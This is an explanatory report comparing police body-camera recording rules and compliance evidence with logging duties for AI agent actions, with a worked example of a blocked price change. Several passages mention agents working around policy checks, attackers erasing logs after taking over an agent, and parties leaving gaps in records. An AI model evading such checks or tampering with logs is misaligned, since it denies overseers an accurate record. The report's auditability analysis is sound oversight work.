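# Lessons from body camera compliance for mandatory logging of AI agent actions

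## Recording duties for police officers and for AI agents

A body-worn camera is a small camera on a police officer's uniform that records sound and video of encounters with the public. Forces that issue the cameras usually write a policy listing the events officers must record, such as traffic stops, arrests and searches. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. It may search a database, edit a file, send an email or make a payment. Regulators and engineers increasingly want agents to keep an action log, a time-ordered record of the instructions an agent received, the tools it used and the results. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets logging duties for the systems it classes as high-risk.

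Both duties exist so that someone who was not present, such as a supervisor, a court or an injured customer, can later find out what happened. Both are weakened because the party whose conduct is in question often has some control over the record. For body cameras, more than ten years of trials, audits and court files provide evidence of this weakness. Logging rules for agents are much newer and have no comparable history.

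### How a body-worn camera makes a record

When an officer switches on a body camera at the start of a shift, the camera goes into standby. It films continuously but keeps only the most recent stretch of video, called the pre-event buffer, which it overwrites as new video comes in. The officer activates the camera, or starts a saved recording, by pressing the record button. The recording includes the buffer and everything the camera films until the officer stops it. If nobody activates the camera, it saves no footage of the event.

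A late activation can still leave a usable record if the camera's buffer is long enough to cover the delay. Police in the Australian state of Victoria use a 30-second buffer, according to the Victorian Auditor-General's *Managing Body-Worn Cameras* (2022). The Portland Police Bureau's *0620.00 Body-Worn Camera Use and Management* also provides for 30 seconds, but without sound. Los Angeles keeps two minutes. In the LAPD's *Body Worn Video Pre-Activation Buffer Best Practice* (2020), the chief of police told staff that those two minutes were often pivotal in showing that officers had tried to calm a situation before using force.

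Some cameras can also start without an officer pressing the button. In Portland, turning on a car's emergency lights or drawing a gun sends a 30-second Bluetooth signal that starts every compatible camera in range, including colleagues' cameras. The feature seems to be rare. For *Adopting and Implementing Body-Worn Cameras* (2026), Henry, Rojek and colleagues surveyed US police agencies in 2025. Only eight of the 640 agencies with cameras reported automatic triggers, while 85% had a pre-event buffer.

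At the end of the shift, the officer docks the camera, which uploads the footage. In most US agencies, it goes to an outside company's cloud service. The officer also tags each recording by type of incident, usually by hand, and the tag determines how long the footage is kept. The Victorian Auditor-General lists retention periods of 90 days for footage without evidential value and ten years for burglaries, thefts and assaults, after which the system deletes the file. A wrong tag can therefore cause the system to delete evidence without anyone choosing to delete it. Retention periods vary widely between agencies, even for the same event. When Henry and colleagues asked how long agencies would keep video of a traffic stop that ended in a written warning, 58% answered between a month and a year and 31% between one and five years. About 3% would keep it for less than a month, and another 3% indefinitely.

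Cameras also record their own operation. Axon's *Device Audit Trail*, an exhibit in a New York court case, lists when one of the company's cameras powered on, each press and release of its button, the absence of sound during buffering, and the start of the recording. This is very close to an action log. The camera writes it automatically and includes what the officer did to the camera, whether or not any footage exists.

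US police forces adopted body cameras quickly after August 2014, when an officer shot and killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri. The Police Executive Research Forum's *Body-Worn Cameras A Decade Later* (2023) also attributes this to the death of Freddie Gray in Baltimore police custody in 2015, a presidential task force, more convenient video technology and close to $70 million in federal grants. *Body-Worn Cameras in Law Enforcement Agencies, 2016* (Hyland, 2018), a Bureau of Justice Statistics report, found that 47% of US agencies had acquired cameras by 2016. In the 2025 survey the share was 91.6%, but only 28% of the agencies replied, and those with cameras may have been more likely to reply.

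Police agencies had mixed motives for adopting body cameras. In a 2015 survey by the Forum, nearly 92% of agencies gave accountability, transparency and legitimacy as their primary reason. Hyland's respondents, who could select any number of reasons, chose officer safety (82%) and fewer complaints (81%) more often than accountability (74%), and only 34% chose reducing the use of force. Police forces wanted the cameras partly for their own protection, which matters when deciding who sees the footage.

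### What an AI agent leaves behind

An AI agent is built around a large language model, which produces text and cannot send an email by itself. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding software carries it out by calling a tool. The software then returns the result to the model, which chooses the next step. Every request passes through this software, so it is the natural place for a log. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a design in which the software writes one entry before each action, another after it and another if the action fails.

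Nearly all proposals for what a log entry should contain include the time, the tool and its inputs, the result and some link to the request that triggered the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) adds the agent's permissions, the relevant policy, the data it touched and any escalation. For handoffs between agents, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the identity of both agents and a reference to the parent task, because otherwise nobody can tell which agent was responsible for, say, deleting a file. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for recording the plans that the agent considered and rejected. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the content, instead of the content itself. This protects privacy, but the log alone can no longer show what an email said.

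Take an invented example. A manufacturer's contract for packaging gives a 5% discount on orders of at least 10,000 units. A purchasing manager asks an agent to reprice the contract with the discount, email the supplier and book an order for 12,000 units. Under a company rule, any price change above 3% needs a manager's specific approval first. A good log would look roughly like this:

| Time | Event | Contents of the entry |
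|---|---|---|
| 09:00:04 | Manager gives the task | Manager's name, full instruction, session number, the agent's permissions (edit contracts, send email, order up to €30,000) |
| 09:00:09 | Agent reads the contract | Document number and version, the discount clause |
| 09:00:31 | Agent tries to change the price | Old price €2.40, new price €2.28, the rule and its version, result: blocked for lack of approval |
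| 09:12:50 | Manager approves | Manager's name, the exact change |
| 09:12:52 | Agent changes the price | Old and new price, new contract version, link to the approval |
| 09:12:58 | Agent emails the supplier | Recipient, full text, the mail server's message number |
| 09:13:05 | Agent books the order | 12,000 units, €27,360, order number from the purchasing system |

Three actions leave seven entries. A log with only the last three would not help settle the most likely dispute, which is whether anyone authorised the new price. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar case, in which a policy check blocks an agent's first email and a human approves a modified one. It points out that without the middle steps, an auditor cannot distinguish a run that followed the rule from one that worked around it. It also separates coverage, which is whether an action appears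 in the log at all, from fidelity, which is whether the log keeps enough detail to reconstruct the action. An entry that reads "email sent" but omits the text provides coverage without fidelity.

Nian and colleagues formalize the point about missing details. Suppose that checking a policy π requires a set of fields F(π). If one of those fields is absent from every step that could have supplied it, the check returns "undecidable" rather than "comply" or "violate", regardless of how many events the log contains. Checking the company's 3% rule requires the old price, the new price, the approver and the times of the approval and the change. If the software never records who approved a change, the log can't be used to determine whether the agent obeyed the rule.

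Some of the events in the table also leave traces outside the company. The supplier has the email and will have the order in its books. An investigator can find missing recordings by using these traces as an independent event list, meaning a list of events kept by someone other than the recorded party. Dispatch records serve this purpose for body cameras. The Victorian Auditor-General, for example, compared footage with the jobs to which police had sent officers. But the blocked attempt at 09:00:31 left no trace outside the company, so if the log omits it, no outsider will know to ask about it.

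### Five points of failure

Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, four concerning the content of the record and the fifth its integrity. Their definition requires a system to preserve and expose its evidence, but retention and access are not separate dimensions. Both have caused enough trouble with police cameras to deserve separate treatment, so a more practical division follows the life of the record: capture, completeness, retention, integrity and access.

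Capture fails when an event or action is never recorded. Police Chief Magazine's *Variations of Body-Worn Camera Activations* gives three possible reasons why an officer did not activate a camera: the officer forgot, decided not to or had no time. An AI agent's action goes unrecorded when it takes a route that the logging software does not cover. The best evidence on capture comes from randomised trials that varied how much discretion officers had over recording, and from police departments' activation rates, which measure the share of events requiring a recording that were recorded.

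A record can also begin properly and still omit important events. Officers mute the sound or stop recording early, and agent logs often leave out retries, approvals and handoffs. Some gaps are legitimate. Portland, for example, forbids officers to record interviews with sexual assault victims without the victim's consent. It also requires officers to state on camera why they are stopping a recording and to write down the reason afterward. Gaps in agent logs need explanations too, since a missing step may mean that the step never happened or that the software failed to record it. Nian and colleagues suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem open.

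Retention involves how long records are kept and what it costs to keep them. Both police footage and agent logs can be lost because a retention period expired or an upload failed. Under a zero data retention arrangement, the provider, the organisation that develops and supplies the AI system, does not store prompts and outputs after processing, with some exceptions. Cases of lost police recordings show how such losses happen, and lawmakers have responded by setting minimum storage periods.

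Integrity means that a record is not improperly changed after the event. Victoria's system keeps the original whenever an officer edits a copy, and even administrators cannot alter the audit logs, which preserve details of a recording after its deletion. However, the force did not regularly review those logs, and it rejected the auditor's recommendation that it start. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence of the takeover, and cites a US government cybersecurity centre's call for logs that agents cannot tamper with. The relevant evidence is technical work on tamper-evident logs, which make later changes detectable, for instance by using hashes to link each entry to the one before it.

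Finally, even a perfect record is of little use to someone who cannot see it. Access depends on the custodian, whoever stores the record and can grant or refuse access to it. For body camera footage, this is usually the police force itself. In 2016, according to Hyland, about 60% of US agencies with cameras in service let officers view their own footage without a formal request, and 20% let the local prosecutor view footage on the same terms. *When Agents Act Unwatched* proposes separate views of an AI agent's log. Auditors would see policy versions and overrides, for example, while an affected person would see only the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the responsible provider and the available remedy. The main evidence on access comes from disclosure laws and records of how police forces apply them.

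### Where the comparison breaks down

A police officer wearing a body camera both operates the camera and is recorded by it. With an AI agent, these roles are split among the model that acts, the provider that builds the system, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it in its own work. The Singapore Consensus makes developers responsible for building the logging, deployers for configuring and protecting it, and whoever coordinates several agents for keeping their records consistent. The party with a motive to leave a gap in the records is therefore often the deployer, whose position is closer to a police department's than to an officer's. Enforcement also differs, because nobody can discipline a model the way a police force can discipline an officer.

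An AI agent is not always separate from the system that records it. *An Agentic Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention System for Personalized Sleep Support* (2026) describes a prototype agent that adjusts a person's phone reminders. The agent saves its own log, including the reasons for its decisions, and follows an instruction file that users can edit to change what it records.

Software can log by default, without anyone pressing a button. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action beforehand and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Continuous filming by every officer would be far more expensive and intrusive, so the usual excuses for gaps in camera footage apply poorly to agents. Yet not all agent software keeps such records. Yu examined ZeroClaw, a popular open-source agent framework of 200 files, and found ordinary logging code in 68 of them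 but no structured audit trail of the agent's actions.

Officers and software also fail to record in different ways. An officer under stress may forget to turn on the camera one day and remember the next, whereas software always omits what nobody configured it to record, however serious the incident. A 90% activation rate is meaningful for a police department, but an agent might log every email and no approvals, so an average of the two rates would be misleading. However, a competent inspector could find such a gap by reading the configuration before anything went wrong, while no one can check in advance whether an officer will forget.

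Police agencies already have more footage than they can watch, and Henry and colleagues describe reviews that cover particular incidents or a handful of random videos. A busy AI agent could produce thousands of log entries in a day. Unlike video, structured entries allow a program to check every one against a rule, provided they include the necessary fields. The log's contents may be a harder problem than its volume. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that a complete log may contain personal data and access credentials, which make it a valuable target. Deployers therefore have a legitimate reason to record less, delete sooner and restrict access, which a dishonest deployer could also use as a pretext.

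## Randomised trials of officers' discretion over recording

Most body-camera trials tested whether cameras reduce police use of force and complaints. Researchers tracked officers' use of the record button mainly to check that the experiment was being carried out as planned. These checks are at least as useful as the main results for anyone designing a duty to record, because they show how officers used whatever discretion they had.

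Randomised trials of body cameras assign the cameras to officers or shifts at random, so the camera is the most likely cause of any difference too large to be luck. But the trials almost never randomised how much discretion officers had over recording, which is the main reason their results are hard to interpret.

### Recording everything and recording by choice

The first randomised trial ran for twelve months from February 2012 in Rialto, a Californian city of about 100,000 people. All 54 frontline officers took part. Each week the researchers randomly assigned the coming shifts to have cameras or not, for a total of 489 shifts with cameras and 499 without. On camera shifts, officers had to film every encounter with the public and tell people that the camera was running. The only exceptions were sexual assaults on minors and dealings with informants. The researchers compared the hours of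 footage with the shift plan to check whether officers were wearing the cameras when they should.

Rialto's police logged 8 uses of force in shifts with cameras and 17 in shifts without them, which is a small total. One of the trial's two tests found a statistically significant difference, one that chance alone would rarely produce. In the other, the estimated rate without cameras was 2.08 times the rate with them, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 4.78, so the data were also compatible with no difference.

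In Rialto, complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to 3 during it. Two of the three concerned shifts with cameras and one concerned a shift without, so complaints fell about as much on both kinds of shift. The same officers worked both and may have carried better habits from one to the other, or something else may have changed in Rialto that year. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime programmes, credits the Rialto programme with a significant effect on force but not on complaints. It rates that programme "Promising" but rates body cameras as a general practice "Ineffective" at reducing force.

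Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in police use of force in the presence of body-worn cameras*, reported on ten experiments that followed Rialto's design and covered eight police departments, 2,122 officers and 4,915 shifts. The protocol gave officers almost no choice about recording. With a few exceptions, such as serious sexual violence, they had to record every interaction from the time they left the car until the situation had stabilised or the suspect was in custody. They also had to tell people about the recording. Averaged over the ten experiments, cameras made no difference to the use of force. But force fell at some sites and rose at others, by more than chance would easily explain, and the researchers suspected that officers had not followed the protocol everywhere.

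They sorted the sites using two kinds of information. Some departments had simply told them that officers were deciding for themselves when to use the cameras. For other sites, the researchers relied on daily logs or on data that the cameras saved automatically. A control shift with at least a minute of footage counted as a breach, since nobody should have been wearing a camera, and so did a camera shift with no footage at all. At three sites, officers had largely kept to the protocol, and force was 37% lower in camera shifts than in control shifts. At four sites, officers had used the cameras as they saw fit in both kinds of shift, and there was no difference. At the remaining three, officers had left the cameras behind on control shifts but had chosen when to record on camera shifts. There, force was 71% higher with cameras. (The study's abstract counts four sites in this last group, but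 its list of sites has three.)

The case against discretion rests on the 37% and 71% figures, which are weaker evidence than they look. Cameras were randomly assigned to shifts within each site, so each site's own result is experimental, but sites were not randomly assigned to follow the protocol. Whether they followed it depended on chiefs, supervisors and officers, and a department that can get its officers to follow a recording rule may differ in other ways that matter. For example, its officers may expect someone to watch the footage, in which case the camera would restrain them more than it would elsewhere. Ariel and colleagues planned the subgroup comparison in advance, which guards against choosing a grouping to suit the results but does not make the groups alike.

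The high-compliance group is also small. Its three sites had 160 of the 2,122 officers, and two of those sites had only 22 and 23 officers. The footage test was lenient too. A camera shift with a single short clip would have passed, so "high compliance" need not mean that officers filmed every encounter.

Ariel and colleagues offer two possible reasons why force rose when officers chose when to record. Officers may turn the camera on when an encounter is already getting out of hand, and turning it on at that point may make a suspect angrier. The first cannot explain the increase by itself, because force counts towards a shift's total whether or not anyone films it. The second could, but so could differences in reporting or arrests. Officers report their own use of force, and an officer who has just filmed a struggle has good reason to report it. Ariel and colleagues assumed that officers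 under-reported force equally with and without cameras. They also measured force per arrest, so if cameras made officers less willing to arrest people, the rate would rise without any additional force. An earlier experiment in Mesa, Arizona, which they cite, found that officers without cameras were more likely to make an arrest.

Later research has not settled the matter. *Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 30 studies. On average, force was 6.8% lower with cameras, but the confidence interval ran from a 19.5% decrease to a 7.9% increase. Complaints were 16.6% lower, but it was unclear whether officers were behaving better or people were complaining less for some other reason. When the reviewers compared studies by how much discretion officers had, cameras seemed more likely to reduce force where agencies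 restricted it tightly. The reviewers called for more testing of this, which is needed because the comparison again depends on rules that agencies chose for themselves.

### A strict rule in Washington, DC

If discretion spoils the effect of cameras, they should reduce the use of force in a large department where officers obey a strict recording rule. Washington's Metropolitan Police Department seemed to be such a department. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 of its officers and left 1,035 without. They assigned cameras to officers rather than to shifts, so no officer was supposed to alternate between working with and without a camera, as officers in Rialto did. They followed both groups for at least seven months.

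The department ordered officers to start recording as soon as they received a call or began an action of their own. Its list of events to record, which Yokum and colleagues reprint in an appendix, has 23 entries, including traffic stops, arrests, searches, prisoner transports and guard duty at hospitals. Officers could also record other incidents if they thought it appropriate, but they had much less freedom to leave something out.

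Cameras had no detectable effect on uses of force or complaints. The best estimate was 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 87 and a 95% confidence interval from about 97 fewer to 245 more. The estimate for complaints was 57 more per 1,000 officers, with a standard error of 41, which was also not statistically significant. Yokum and colleagues also analysed the seven police districts separately and found small, statistically insignificant effects in all of them.

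Yokum and colleagues concluded that failure to record was not a widespread problem. Officers with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, against 14 for officers in the control group, some of whom had obtained cameras anyway. The researchers also compared the number of videos on each day of 2016 with the number of calls that had a case number and at least one camera-wearing officer on the scene. On 98% of days there were at least as many videos as calls. On the other days, the number of videos averaged 96% of the number of calls.

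This is a generous measure of compliance. Two officers at one call can produce two videos, and the second would offset a call that nobody filmed. The comparison leaves out street stops that never received a case number. A video also counts toward the day's total even if the officer started recording after a struggle. Washington's officers clearly used their cameras a great deal, but it is harder to tell whether they recorded the events that mattered most.

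Even so, the trial counts against the idea that a department can reduce force just by making officers record nearly everything. It provides much less evidence about the other half of the discretion finding, that force increased where officers chose when to record, because every officer with a camera was under the same order and there was no group with more freedom to compare. Yokum and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of cameras may depend on discretion and leave the question to future experiments. The protocol in the ten earlier experiments also combined recording with a spoken warning, so the warning may partly explain the lower force at the compliant sites.

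### Officers who left the camera off

The study that came closest to randomising officers' discretion took place in Rocinha, a favela of about 120,000 people in Rio de Janeiro. Magaloni, Melo and Robles (2023), in *Warriors and Vigilantes as Police Officers*, worked with the military police there from December 2015 to November 2016. The trial randomly assigned cameras to shifts and, for part of the period, also randomly assigned the recording rule. Some units had to film their entire shift, while others had to film only their interactions with the public. The researchers expected officers to find it harder to refuse if they had to film all the time.

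Officers strongly disliked the whole-shift rule, and attempts to improve compliance failed. The researchers dropped the rule in July 2016, when they still had too little data for a firm comparison. The best available test of discretion therefore failed because officers kept deciding for themselves when to record, whichever rule applied.

Once the researchers began collecting daily changes to the rosters, more than 90% of camera assignments went as planned. Officers were supposed to film every incident they registered, but they left the cameras off in about half of them. Across all the cameras, recording time averaged 1.4 minutes per hour.

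Officers with cameras also registered less police work. Stop-and-searches and similar encounters fell by 39%, responses to calls from the operations centre by 43% and responses to requests in the street by 60%. Magaloni and colleagues believe that officers avoided encounters so that they would not have to film them. Officers may also have had some of the same encounters without reporting them. The leader of each unit reported its incidents, and the researchers think many interactions probably never entered the register. An officer who wanted no trace of an encounter could leave the camera off and file no report. Officers filmed half of the incidents they reported, so the true share of encounters on film may have been well below half.

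Magaloni and colleagues matched camera data to survey answers and found that officers who said they had injured someone with a firearm recorded less than others. Officers who reported more hostility from residents, such as insults or thrown stones, recorded more. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, officers with more experience of armed confrontations also recorded more. These are correlations from about 250 survey responses, but the basic pattern makes sense. A recording exposes an officer who has done something wrong, and one officer told the researchers, "Nobody is obligated to generate proof against themselves." A recording also protects an officer from a resident's false accusation, which gives officers who face hostility a reason to record.

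The trial randomly assigned the weeks in which the unit's two supervisors wore cameras. When they wore them, the probability that a shift registered an incident rose from about 1% to 4%. Magaloni and colleagues report that officers also used their cameras more, but the "300%" in their paper refers to the increase in registered incidents, not recording. With only two supervisors, the effect is hard to measure and may depend a good deal on who they were.

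Orders from the police command had less lasting effect. In May 2016 the command announced that officers had to record every incident they registered and could receive a formal warning if they refused. Camera use rose and then fell again, because local supervisors did not report those who disobeyed. In the surveys, 80% of officers knew about the penalties, but only 9% said they had ever received a warning. A coordinator and six officers managed the footage full time, and even they watched very little of it.

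A second Brazilian trial had better results, though its recording seems to have been equally patchy. In *Monitoring Technology*, Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2021) gave cameras to 150 randomly chosen officers out of 445 in five police precincts in the southern state of Santa Catarina for 14 weeks in 2018. Officers usually went out in pairs or larger groups, so more than half of the dispatches had at least one camera. Officers with cameras had to record whenever a dispatch involved contact with the public, with few exceptions.

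Officers recorded 24% of the dispatches at which someone was supposed to have a camera. This figure understates compliance, since many dispatches involved no contact with anyone. In the control group, 47.3% of reports did not describe the type of incident. If none of those dispatches involved the public, officers should have recorded at most 52.7% of the total, and they recorded a little under half of that. This estimate depends on a guess about those reports, but it is close to Rio's figure.

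Officers also recorded more often when a junior officer wore the camera (25% of dispatches) than when a more senior officer did (18.9%). Barbosa and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. Junior officers may be more comfortable with new technology and may have more to gain from following the rules early in their careers. They also deal more directly with the public, while senior officers often stand back and supervise. A junior officer's camera may also restrain senior officers nearby. The trial cannot separate these explanations because it assigned cameras at random, but not rank.

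Use of force was 61% lower at dispatches with cameras. Force was rare even without them, occurring at 0.69% of control dispatches, so the estimate rests on few incidents. Officers also reported their own use of force. But cameras seem to have made their reports more thorough, with 69% more reports of domestic violence, and more thorough reporting would normally increase recorded force. The drop appeared only when junior officers wore the cameras. On two randomly chosen days a week, when nobody was supposed to wear a camera, the effect on force disappeared but some of the improvement in reporting remained.

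Barbosa and colleagues argue that earlier trials missed such effects because of what they compared. An officer in the control group often works beside a colleague who has a camera. If that camera restrains both officers, a comparison between them understates its effect. Barbosa and colleagues reanalysed their own data using comparisons like those in earlier trials. When they compared officers with and without cameras, as in Washington, the 61% reduction shrank to 26.5%. When they compared days with and without cameras, much as Rialto and the ten experiments had compared shifts, it shrank to about 16%. Neither of the smaller effects was statistically significant.

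This is a reasonable objection to the Washington result. Officers from both groups attended about a third of Washington's calls, and only control officers attended another third, so a camera was present at roughly half of the calls that control officers attended. That could have hidden part of any effect. But if cameras had also restrained the control officers, force should have fallen across the whole department once the cameras were introduced. Yokum and colleagues checked and found no such change in either group.

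### Assigning cameras and assigning duties

The table sets the recording rule and the evidence of compliance beside what happened to force.

| Trial | Recording rule | Evidence of recording | Force with cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rialto | Every encounter | Footage hours checked against shifts | 8 incidents against 17 |
| Ten experiments, three compliant sites | Every encounter | Officers largely kept to the protocol | 37% lower |
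| Ten experiments, three sites with discretion on camera shifts | Every encounter on paper, officers' choice in practice | Officers chose when to record | 71% higher |
| Washington, DC | 23 kinds of event | At least one video per call on 98% of days | No significant change |
| Rio de Janeiro | Interactions with the public; whole shifts for some units until July 2016 | About half of registered incidents | 27 shooting events, too few to test |
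| Santa Catarina | Dispatches involving the public | 24% of dispatches with cameras | 61% lower |

The results from Washington and Santa Catarina suggest that discretion is not the main factor in whether cameras reduce force. If it were, force should have fallen clearly in Washington and risen in Santa Catarina, but nearly the opposite happened. The two places differ in many ways, including their levels of violence and how the researchers counted, so this does not prove that discretion is harmless. But it does make the 37% and 71% from the ten experiments a poor basis for predicting the effect of a stricter rule elsewhere.

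These trials measure the effect of giving officers cameras, whether or not they turn them on, so they are limited evidence about a duty to record. They are designed this way because comparing officers who recorded with those who did not would mix the effect of recording with the reasons for their choice. In Rio, for example, the drop in police work largely disappeared in shifts where officers turned their cameras on. Recording may have removed the reluctance to work, but Magaloni and colleagues think it more likely that officers recorded when they knew the footage would not incriminate them. To measure the effect of a duty to record, researchers would have to assign different duties at random and get officers to obey them, which proved difficult in Rio.

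Reducing force is not the only reason to keep a record, since footage can be useful evidence even if the camera changed nobody's behaviour. Lum and colleagues found that research had not directly examined whether cameras strengthen police accountability. A trial could show no effect on force and still produce thousands of useful recordings, as Washington's probably did. Conversely, Santa Catarina's cameras may have restrained officers at many dispatches that left no footage.

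The compliance figures are therefore the firmer evidence about a duty to record. In both Brazilian trials, officers had a camera and a written rule but still seem to have recorded only about half of what they should have, even though researchers were watching and, in Rio, trying to get them to record more. Police departments' routine activation rates, including those from cameras that start automatically, may be quite different. We can also learn little from the trials about the rarest and most serious events, such as shootings, because even a year of data in Rocinha contained only 27 of them.

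For AI agents, the important questions are who can switch off or narrow logging, and whether the log could harm that party. This is usually the deployer, and in a dispute over an unauthorised payment the log may be the best evidence against it. The deployer may then prefer to record less, like the officers in Rocinha who had injured someone. Moving control of logging from the team that runs the agent to the company's compliance department would help if the team is careless, but less if the company would rather have no record. An outside custodian would be better, unless the log could harm it too. For instance, a provider whose model made the mistake might also want the entry to disappear.

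## Activation data from police departments

Police departments' own data cover far more events than the Brazilian trials did, over longer periods and without researchers present. But a department cannot calculate its activation rate from footage alone, because the footage doesn't show how many events went unrecorded. It also needs a list of the events that officers should have recorded.

### Matching videos to dispatch records

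The Victorian Auditor-General took that list from the state police's electronic duty returns. The returns show the jobs that emergency call takers and police stations sent officers to, and who attended each one. For March 2021, the auditors obtained 228,321 job records and details of 228,144 videos. One job can produce several videos and many jobs require none, so the similar totals are not evidence of good compliance.

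The auditors therefore matched videos to individual jobs, using a method described in an appendix to the Victorian Auditor-General's report. They split each job into one record per attending officer. After consulting the police, they removed the types of job that did not seem to involve contact with the public. They then picked 140 jobs at random, covering 308 attendances by individual officers, and looked for a video to match each attendance. They allowed some leeway on timing, because officers usually update the returns after the event, and checked possible matches by hand.

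Officers recorded in 83.6% of the cases where the policy required it (95% confidence interval: 78.2% to 87.8%). In 9.9% of jobs, none of the officers present recorded anything. The first figure shows how well individual officers follow the rule, but the second matters more to a court or a complainant, who may be able to rely on a colleague's video if one officer didn't record.

This test is stricter than the comparison of daily totals in Washington, but a match shows only that a video exists. The video may start late or have no sound.

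Matching was laborious partly because only 51% of Victoria's video files carried the number of the dispatched job. The force had introduced this labelling but did not enforce it. The force also took more than three years to develop a dashboard for supervisors, because it struggled to find a set of events to compare the videos with. The finished dashboard still did not show whether officers had recorded every incident they should have. The force had set a target of 80% compliance in 2019 and did not know that it had probably met it by March 2021.

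Dispatch records make a good event list because many entries begin with a call from the public, which officers do not control. The records are only partly independent, though, because officers in Victoria add what they did and how the job ended, and a stop that an officer initiates may not appear at all.

Suppose a department sends officers to 1,000 jobs that require a recording, and 730 of them have video. The measured activation rate is 73%. The officers also make 200 stops that dispatch never listed, and they record 80 of those. The true rate is (730 + 80) / (1,000 + 200), or 67.5%. An auditor would find 80 videos that match no job but no trace of the other 120 stops. Even if the auditor knew that there had been 200 stops, but nothing else about them, the true rate could be anywhere from 60.8% (if officers recorded none) to 77.5% (if they recorded all of them). The possible error grows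 with the share of police work that officers start themselves, which is also the work whose records they control most.

### How much officers record

Activation rates can rise quickly. Katz and Huff (2022), in *The Achilles heel of Police Body-Worn Cameras*, examined 146,601 incidents in Phoenix, Arizona, between May 2017 and November 2018. At first, officers had to activate their cameras when they made contact with a member of the public, and did so in about 40% of incidents. From March 2018, they had to activate them when they set out for a call, and the rate rose to about 73%. By May 2022 it was about 90%, Katz said in an interview for *Study shows policy is largest factor for police camera participation* (Hahne, 2022).

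A press summary of the study, *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to activate body-worn cameras* (2022), gives much larger figures, reporting that activation rose 315% after the department announced the change and 295% after the change took effect. These are almost certainly increases in the odds of activation (recorded incidents divided by unrecorded ones), because a 295% increase in a 40% activation rate would give an impossible 158%. At a rate of 40% the odds are 0.40/0.60, or 0.67. At 73% they are 0.73/0.27, or 2.70, an increase of about 306%. Small differences from the published figures are expected because the researchers' model also adjusted for the type of incident, the officer and the neighbourhood. The activation rate rose by 33 percentage points, or about 83%.

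The department announced the change in August 2017, and activation had already risen by the full amount before the new rule took effect, so the rule's wording cannot explain the whole increase. Officers may have started early, supervisors may have paid more attention, or people may have got used to the cameras. The study had no comparison group, and the summary warns against treating the findings as causal. The new rule does have a practical advantage, because officers can press the button in the car and don't have to remember it at the door or decide whether an encounter has begun.

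The rates in Milwaukee look much worse. *To activate, or not to activate?* (Oglesby-Neal, Peterson and Lawrence, 2024) analysed 1,066,112 events there, counting each officer at an event separately. Officers recorded 41.5% of calls for service and 44.1% of the activities they started themselves. They were more likely to record crimes against people, traffic stops and events that ended in a citation, detention or arrest. Many of the unrecorded events may therefore have involved little contact with the public, in which case compliance was higher than the raw rates.

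| Place and period | What the researchers counted | Share with video |
|---|---|---|
| Victoria, March 2021 | Each officer at a job that required recording | 83.6% |
| Victoria, March 2021 | Each job that required recording, with video from any officer | 90.1% |
| Phoenix, 2017 to 2018 | Incidents involving officers with cameras | About 40%, then 73% |
| Milwaukee | Each officer at a call for service | 41.5% |
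| Milwaukee | Each officer at an activity that police started | 44.1% |

A department could rank much higher in this table just by excluding more kinds of event from the count. Anyone who publishes an activation rate should therefore also publish the list of events used to calculate it.

Averages also hide large differences between officers. Lawrence, McClure and colleagues (2019), in *Activation of Body-Worn Cameras*, followed 40 officers in Anaheim, California, for their first six months with cameras in 2015. The average activation rate rose from 3% to 54%, but individual officers' averages over the six months ranged from 0% to 72%. *An Officer-Level Examination of the Prevalence and Correlates of Police Body-Worn Camera* (2024) reports that activation rates among 149 officers ranged from 0% to 88% of calls for service. Over time, some of these officers recorded less, some recorded more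 and then less, and others recorded more before levelling off.

Personal characteristics explain little of this variation. The study of the 149 officers found few links between activation and officers' demographics, assignments or performance. In Phoenix, male officers recorded about 70% of their incidents and female officers 59%, a small difference compared with the range of 0% to 88%. Precincts in Phoenix also differed, perhaps because colleagues and supervisors set local habits.

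*Activate Compliance* (Boivin, Poirier and D'Elia, 2022) avoided some of the problems with the Milwaukee figures by looking only at situations in which a detailed policy required recording. During a ten-month pilot, activation depended on the type of encounter and on officers' experience and gender. Because gaps followed a pattern even where the rule clearly applied, pure chance is an unlikely explanation, but several others remain possible.

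### Why recordings are missing

An officer may fail to record because they forgot, ran out of time, decided not to or misunderstood the rule. All four appear in the data as a job with no video, so researchers have to look for patterns that fit one explanation better than another.

Lack of time probably explains few of the gaps in recording overall, though it may explain some of the most important ones. If it were the main cause, officers should record violent incidents less often than routine ones, but in Phoenix they recorded about 75% of violent and property-related incidents and only 60% of stops and other types of call. Officers in Milwaukee and Anaheim also recorded serious incidents more often. However, dispatchers usually warn officers about a violent call, so officers have time to press the button on the way. They get no such warning when a routine stop suddenly turns into a struggle,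 and activation studies rarely separate these cases from the rest.

Officers should forget less often with practice, which could explain the early increase in Anaheim. Forgetting is a weaker explanation for officers who recorded less over time, and a very weak one for an officer who recorded nothing in six months. Such an officer may have refused to use the camera, but may also have had a faulty one or a job with little public contact.

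When Victorian officers at the same job failed to record, their failures probably tended to coincide. If two officers each failed to record 16.4% of the time, independently of one another, both would fail at the same job about 2.7% of the time (0.164 × 0.164), but no officer recorded in 9.9% of jobs. Jobs with only one officer would account for part of the difference, but police in Victoria usually patrol in groups of two or more. Separate lapses of memory are the least likely cause of this pattern. Colleagues may have agreed that a job did not need recording, followed the same bad habit, been equally surprised by events, or agreed to keep something off camera.

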